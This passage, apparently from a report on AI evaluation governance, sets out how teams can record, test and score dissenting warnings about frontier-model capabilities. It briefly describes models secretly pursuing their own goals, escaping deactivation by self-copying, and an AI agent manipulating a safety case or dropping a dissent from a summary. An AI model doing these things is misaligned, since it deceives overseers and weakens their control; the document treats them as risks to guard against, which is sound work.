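| Question high and low answers alike | Team | Proposed |
| Reserve testing time for dissenters | Team | Proposed, with some support from computer models of science |
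| Print a signed minority note | Team | Used by courts, medical panels and intelligence agencies |
| Set reopening conditions | Team | Used in part by OpenAI |
| Score old judgements | Team | Used in forecasting tournaments |

### What the evaluator writes down

The evaluator writes a note of about a page, starting with a testable claim about a particular model. Even safety engineers often leave their doubts vague. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how engineers record doubts about safety-critical systems such as drones, and found that several published examples amounted to "Unless it doesn't work," which nobody can test. The note should describe what the model would do, with which tools and how much help, and who would judge whether it had succeeded.

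The evaluator then gives a probability and the assumptions behind it. For example, they might say 30% because a model seemed to fail only when it lost its notes. If they write down that reason with the figure, a colleague can question it without disputing the rest of the warning, and everyone knows to revise the figure if the reason proves wrong.

It also helps to specify which kind of doubt a warning raises. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes a rebutting doubt, which is a reason to believe the opposite of a claim, from an undercutting doubt, which is a reason to think the evidence does not support it. If a team has concluded that a model lacks a dangerous ability, "the model can do this" is a rebutting doubt and "our test would have missed it" is an undercutting one. The team should respond to the first by trying to make the model succeed, and to the second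 by checking the test, perhaps on a model already known to have the ability. If the test proves worthless, the team should return to its pre-test estimate of the probability that the model has the ability, but it has no reason to go higher.

Next, the evaluator names one result that they and their colleagues predict differently, and asks the team to run the test that would produce it. Colleagues can easily refuse a general request for more testing, and if they agree to it, nobody knows when to stop.

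Before the test, the evaluator writes down how confident they will be in the warning after each possible result. Suppose they are 30% confident and think the test has a 25% chance of succeeding. If a success would raise their confidence to 90%, a failure must lower it to 10%, because the two figures, weighted by the chance of each result, must average 30%.

The evaluator should put any recommendation, such as delaying a release, on a separate page from the warning's probability estimate. Otherwise, colleagues who oppose the recommendation have a reason to dispute the estimate, and the evaluator has a reason to inflate it.

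### Designing the test with an opponent

In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree design a decisive test together, as Mellers, Yuan and colleagues explain in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (2025) reports two studies, with 6,181 participants in total, that tested three hypotheses about political ideology and resistance to evidence. The researchers registered their plans in advance, so neither side could change the test after seeing the results.

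The Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar with AI risk in 2023, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. Over eight weeks, the participants read, argued online and talked on video calls. They also looked for questions whose answers would most change their estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Most of these questions would have an answer by 2030.

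The two groups' estimates barely converged. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried expert's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried experts who lowered their estimates attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. Lack of effort or understanding does not seem to explain the result. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

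They did learn more about what divided them. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others extinct. The best shared question was about what METR, then called ARC Evals, would find about AI autonomy before 2030. The institute calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by roughly 5%.

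An evaluation team should be able to do better, because its members disagree about what one model can do now, and a good test can largely settle that. But the study gives little reason to expect that more discussion will lead a dissenter and their colleagues to agree, so an hour would be better spent writing the test. Each side could first summarise the other's argument in a way the other side accepts, then say how likely it thinks each test result is. Nobody has tested this shortened procedure.

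The evaluator and the team should take particular care over the wording of any question meant to settle their disagreement. One reader of the institute's summary was unsure how to interpret a criterion in the METR question, that AI systems could avoid being deactivated "in the wild". It might mean that a system could copy itself across several cloud services, or that it could break into secure computing clusters, which the reader thought much harder. Two people could agree to settle their argument with this question and then disagree about whether the answer was yes.

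### Estimates, follow-up and reserved time

Before the team meets, each member writes down a probability and anything they have seen that others may have missed. The team then shares the observations before the probabilities, the order that worked better in the hidden-profile experiments.

The report should print all the probabilities, because their spread may itself be informative. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) asked 50 copies of a small language model to forecast 100 events. The forecast was more likely to be wrong when the copies' answers varied more, although the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). Copies of one model are a poor substitute for a team of people, so this is only a hint that leaders should be more cautious when evaluators disagree.

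Anyone who follows up on the answers should put the same written questions to everyone, which Anthropic failed to do in its survey about Claude Opus 4.6. A team without time to question everyone can pick people at random.

The team also reserves a fixed share of its testing time for dissenters before anyone knows what they will ask for. Otherwise, each request competes with routine tests in the last days before a release, and most of the people deciding think the dissenter's claim is false. A tenth is a reasonable starting share, though nobody has established the right figure. For six evaluators with ten working days each, that is six person-days. If nobody dissents, the team can spend the time on the weakest part of its argument.

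### Minority reports

Dissenters and their colleagues may still disagree after the test. In *Minority Reports*, philosopher of science Haixin Dang (2023) argues that a scientific group in this position should publish a minority report beside the majority's. When everyone has to approve every sentence, the group tends to say only what nobody objects to. Dang's example is a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Its scientists could not agree on how much melting polar ice sheets would add to sea-level rise, so they left that contribution out. The sea later rose well above their projections.

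A majority report on its own has a similar problem, because readers cannot tell what the minority knew or why it was not persuaded. Dang also expects the majority to write more carefully if a dissent will appear alongside its report. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a justice of the US Supreme Court, observed that an impressive dissent leads the justice writing for the majority to refine the opinion.

One objection is that public disagreement damages a group's cohesion. Dang replies with the example of the Many Smiles Collaboration, in which 21 laboratories tested whether facial expressions influence emotions. Its members, who included supporters and critics of the idea, agreed at the start that anyone with a substantial disagreement could publish a dissent. Nobody needed to, because smaller disagreements fitted into the main text. The organisers reported that the arrangement made people more confident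 about taking part. That is encouraging, but it is the organisers' own account of one project, and the project never had to publish a dissent.

Critics also worry that minority reports will give fringe views a platform, or that groups will write too many of them. Panels at the US National Institutes of Health could write minority reports from 1977 to 2013, and did so only three times in more than 160 reports. This suggests that allowing dissents doesn't necessarily lead to many of them, but panel members may also have felt pressure to agree. By contrast, most Supreme Court decisions are now divided.

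Dang relies on the group to work out which objections are legitimate and so keep out fringe views, which gives the majority a lot of power over the minority. An evaluation team can instead print any note that meets the requirements for a testable claim, whether or not colleagues find it plausible. Someone who thinks every model is secretly plotting would have to name a result that could count against the idea.

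Dang is most concerned about capture by special interests, because industries such as tobacco have used doubt to delay action. In an AI company, commercial pressure is more likely to favour a note doubting a finding of danger than a warning. Such a note should therefore meet the same requirements as a warning, and both should carry their authors' names, as Dang recommends. If naming an evaluator publicly could harm them, the company can give the name to its board and publish only the person's expertise and role.

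The summary needs only a sentence or two, such as "One of six evaluators puts the chance of this ability at 30%; the others say 3%. The test that would best settle it has not been run." Dang's case for minority reports rests on argument and examples, and does not show that groups that use them make better decisions.

### Unresolved doubts in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt any part of one a defeater. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which describes a method for building safety cases, recommends recording the search for defeaters as part of the case. It also suggests writing a countercase, which argues for the opposite conclusion.

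Recording a minority hypothesis as a defeater, a reason to doubt a particular claim, gives it a definite place in the argument. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried this on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for its products. They listed 18 defeaters, each with the claim it challenged, its status and its severity. One, which they classed as severe and unresolved, was that the agent might act faster than its human overseers could respond. Their method also has reviewers ask whether dissenting experts' views have been "smoothed away".

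Under the same method, a decision-maker who feels uneasy about the case writes that down and investigates. The unease becomes a defeater if it survives the investigation and is recorded as resolved if it goes away. However, the researchers have tried the method only on their own examples. They designed tests of whether decision-makers understand a case but have not yet given them to anyone.

Doubt about one step can lower confidence in the whole conclusion. Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined part of a safety case with seven independent components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, the team would have to be 99.3% confident in each component. If a dissenter is only 70% confident in one of them and the other six stay at 99.3%, confidence in the conclusion falls to 67%. Real components are seldom independent, and people can rarely estimate their confidence so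 precisely. But a team can at least ask how much of its argument depends on the disputed step.

Gohar and colleagues propose a card for each defeater, or doubt. The card records who raised the doubt, or at least their expertise, along with their reasons, what would reopen it and any risk that remains. If the team dismisses the doubt, the card keeps the explanation and any disagreement among reviewers. Gohar and colleagues drew on 46 papers and worked through two examples, a drone and a molecular device, but have not yet studied how other people use the cards.

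A team needs to do more than list its doubts. In a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because that would take both great stealth and an understanding of its own situation, and the model fell short on at least one. DeepMind openly listed several defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong). But outside reviewers complained in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that the safety case neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why that risk was acceptable. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or only as research.

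The reviewers also raised a doubt without needing access to the model. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody was trying to hide anything. So a system with enough access might cause severe harm without much stealth. An evaluator who is not allowed to run more tests can still look for counterexamples like this.

### When to look again

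DeepMind's reviewers recommended that a safety case explain what behaviour would invalidate it, because developers are working to improve many of the abilities that the case assumes a model lacks. In the robotics example, the safety claim lasts three months, and a new version of the model must pass a new review before it can add code to the product.

OpenAI already reconsiders its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It also has to revise a report if further training changes the model's abilities or a new integration increases the risk. Six months is a long time when new models arrive every few weeks, so a team should rely more on events like these than on dates to decide when to revisit a warning.

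Some of the most useful events for revisiting a minority warning happen when staff start using a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access. A dissenter could ask for a similar rule that a certain kind of incident reopens the question without another debate.

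The team should also score its old estimates as the answers come in. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. A team therefore can't assume that either group's forecasts deserve more weight, and needs its own records. Six evaluators with ten scored questions each won't have enough data to rank one another reliably, but they can notice if the whole team keeps erring in the same direction.

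### One dissenter and three models

Suppose six evaluators are preparing a report on Model 1. Five of them put the chance that it can finish month-long research projects unaided at 3%. The sixth says 30%, and writes this note:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Model 1 can finish at least half of the research projects that take an experienced researcher about a month, with no help after the first instructions |
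| Evidence | In one run it did about nine days' worth of a project correctly, then lost its notes when its memory filled up |
| Main assumption | It failed because it lost its notes, and its research judgement was good enough |
| Test | Four unpublished projects that staff have already finished, using a better tool for keeping notes |
| Success | The model finishes at least two; for each, two of three outside researchers who don't know who did the work must accept the result |
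| What would change my mind | At least two finished: I go to 86%. Fewer: I go to 12% |
| Owner and time needed | The sixth evaluator, five days |
| Recommendation | On a separate page |

A model that can finish half of such projects has about a 70% chance of finishing at least two out of four, while a model that can finish one in ten has about a 5% chance. Everyone accepts these figures and uses them to update their estimates. Based on the stakes and the cost of testing, the team has also decided to stop when its mean estimate falls below 3%. The mean is now 7.5%, so the test goes ahead in the reserved time.

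Model 1 finishes none of the projects. The dissenter's estimate drops to 12% and the others' to 1%, for a mean of 2.8%, so the team shelves the hypothesis. They will reopen it if a later model finishes three out of four two-week projects. The minority note stays in the report, next to the test result.

Model 2 arrives two months later and finishes only one of the four two-week projects. The check takes a day, and the team keeps the hypothesis on file without reopening it. Model 3 finishes all four. The old estimates were about Model 1, so the team collects new ones. The dissenter estimates 40% and the others 10%, and the team chooses four new month-long projects. The dissenter's warning could still turn out to be right or wrong.

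| | Dissenter | Each colleague | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 3, before testing | 40% | 10% | 15% |
| Dissenter right: after first success | 90% | 61% | 66% |
| Dissenter right: after second success | 99% | 96% | 96% |
| Hypothesis retired: after first failure | 17% | 3.4% | 5.7% |
| Hypothesis retired: after second failure | 6% | 1.1% | 2.0% |

In the first version, Model 3 finishes three projects. The colleagues are still only 61% confident that it has the ability, and one of them suspects that the staff's solutions leaked into the training data. The team runs a second test with projects from another organisation and different judges, and the model finishes two of them. All six evaluators now report that the model has the ability, and leaders decide what safeguards that requires.

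The team then reruns Model 1 with the latest tools, and it still fails, so the dissenter was right about Model 3 and wrong about Model 1. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the dissenter's two estimates score 0.09 and 0.36, a total of 0.45. Each colleague's total is about 0.81, mostly from giving Model 3 only a 10% chance. The team also records that it will reopen its finding that Model 3 has the ability if someone shows that the second set of projects had leaked too.

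In the second version, Model 3 finishes none of the projects. The mean is still 5.7%, so another test is worthwhile, provided it doesn't share a flaw with the first. The dissenter builds a different note-keeping tool and uses other projects, but the model finishes none of those either. The transcripts show that the model kept its notes throughout but spent its second week on experiments that could not have answered the question. The dissenter had assumed that the model's judgement was good enough, and accepts that this was wrong.

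With the mean at 2.0%, the team retires the hypothesis and stops reserving time for it. The team keeps the final estimates and transcripts on file, along with a new reopening condition based on what it has learned. It will reopen the hypothesis if outside researchers, judging blind, prefer a model's choice of the next experiment to an experienced researcher's at least half the time.

### Costs and release deadlines

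The note in this example takes perhaps an hour to write, and the first test takes five of the team's 60 working days. A team with many doubts cannot do this for all of them, and a doubt that could not change any decision needs only a line in the file. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest ranking defeaters by how likely they are to hold up, how much they would weaken the conclusion and how much effort they would take to resolve.

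The team should collect estimates when testing begins, while there is still time to act on them. At OpenAI, dissenters can use the safety reviews between stages as deadlines. The right deadline depends on the danger. A model that can do a month of research unaided may be most dangerous inside the company, so testing it only at public release would be too late.

If time runs out before the claim is tested, leaders can delay the next stage or go ahead with the safeguards they would use if the claim were true. They can also go ahead without those safeguards, but then someone should sign a statement that they knew about the untested claim and its probability. Having to sign gives that person a reason to ask whether a quicker test would do.

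Outside reviewers need to start even earlier. The six people who reviewed DeepMind's case each worked about one day a week for three months. If a company waits until the model is finished to send reviewers its argument and its list of doubts, it is unlikely to get a thorough answer before release.

### How people could game the procedure

Evaluators might exaggerate their estimates to win testing time. Scoring discourages this, because someone who says 30% about claims that hardly ever prove true will build a poor record. But if managers use those scores in pay reviews, evaluators may stop raising unlikely claims, so the scores should affect only how much weight colleagues give to future estimates. A limit of one reserved test per person per release would stop a persistent dissenter from using up everyone else's time.

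The majority can cheat too. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records trivial doubts and leaves out serious ones so that its argument looks well tested. A team could also choose a test it expects the model to fail for irrelevant reasons, or set a reopening condition that no model will meet. The dissenter should therefore approve the test plan and the reopening condition in writing before the test, and someone with no stake in the result should score the test. If the two sides can't agree on a plan, an outside reviewer can choose between their proposals.

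A company can make gaming easier to spot by publishing how many minority notes its evaluators filed, how many it tested and how many turned out to be right. Outside reviewers could also check a random sample of the rejected notes. If no notes were filed, the evaluators might all have agreed, or they might have given up writing notes, and an anonymous survey could help tell which.

AI models may eventually interfere with minority warnings too. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues point out that an AI agent working inside a company could in principle manipulate the safety case for its own use, for instance by making the argument too complicated for anyone to follow. Companies increasingly use models to draft documents, and a model asked for a smooth summary could drop a dissent without any intent to manipulate. Evaluators should write their own notes, and the person who signs the report should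 check the printed version against them.
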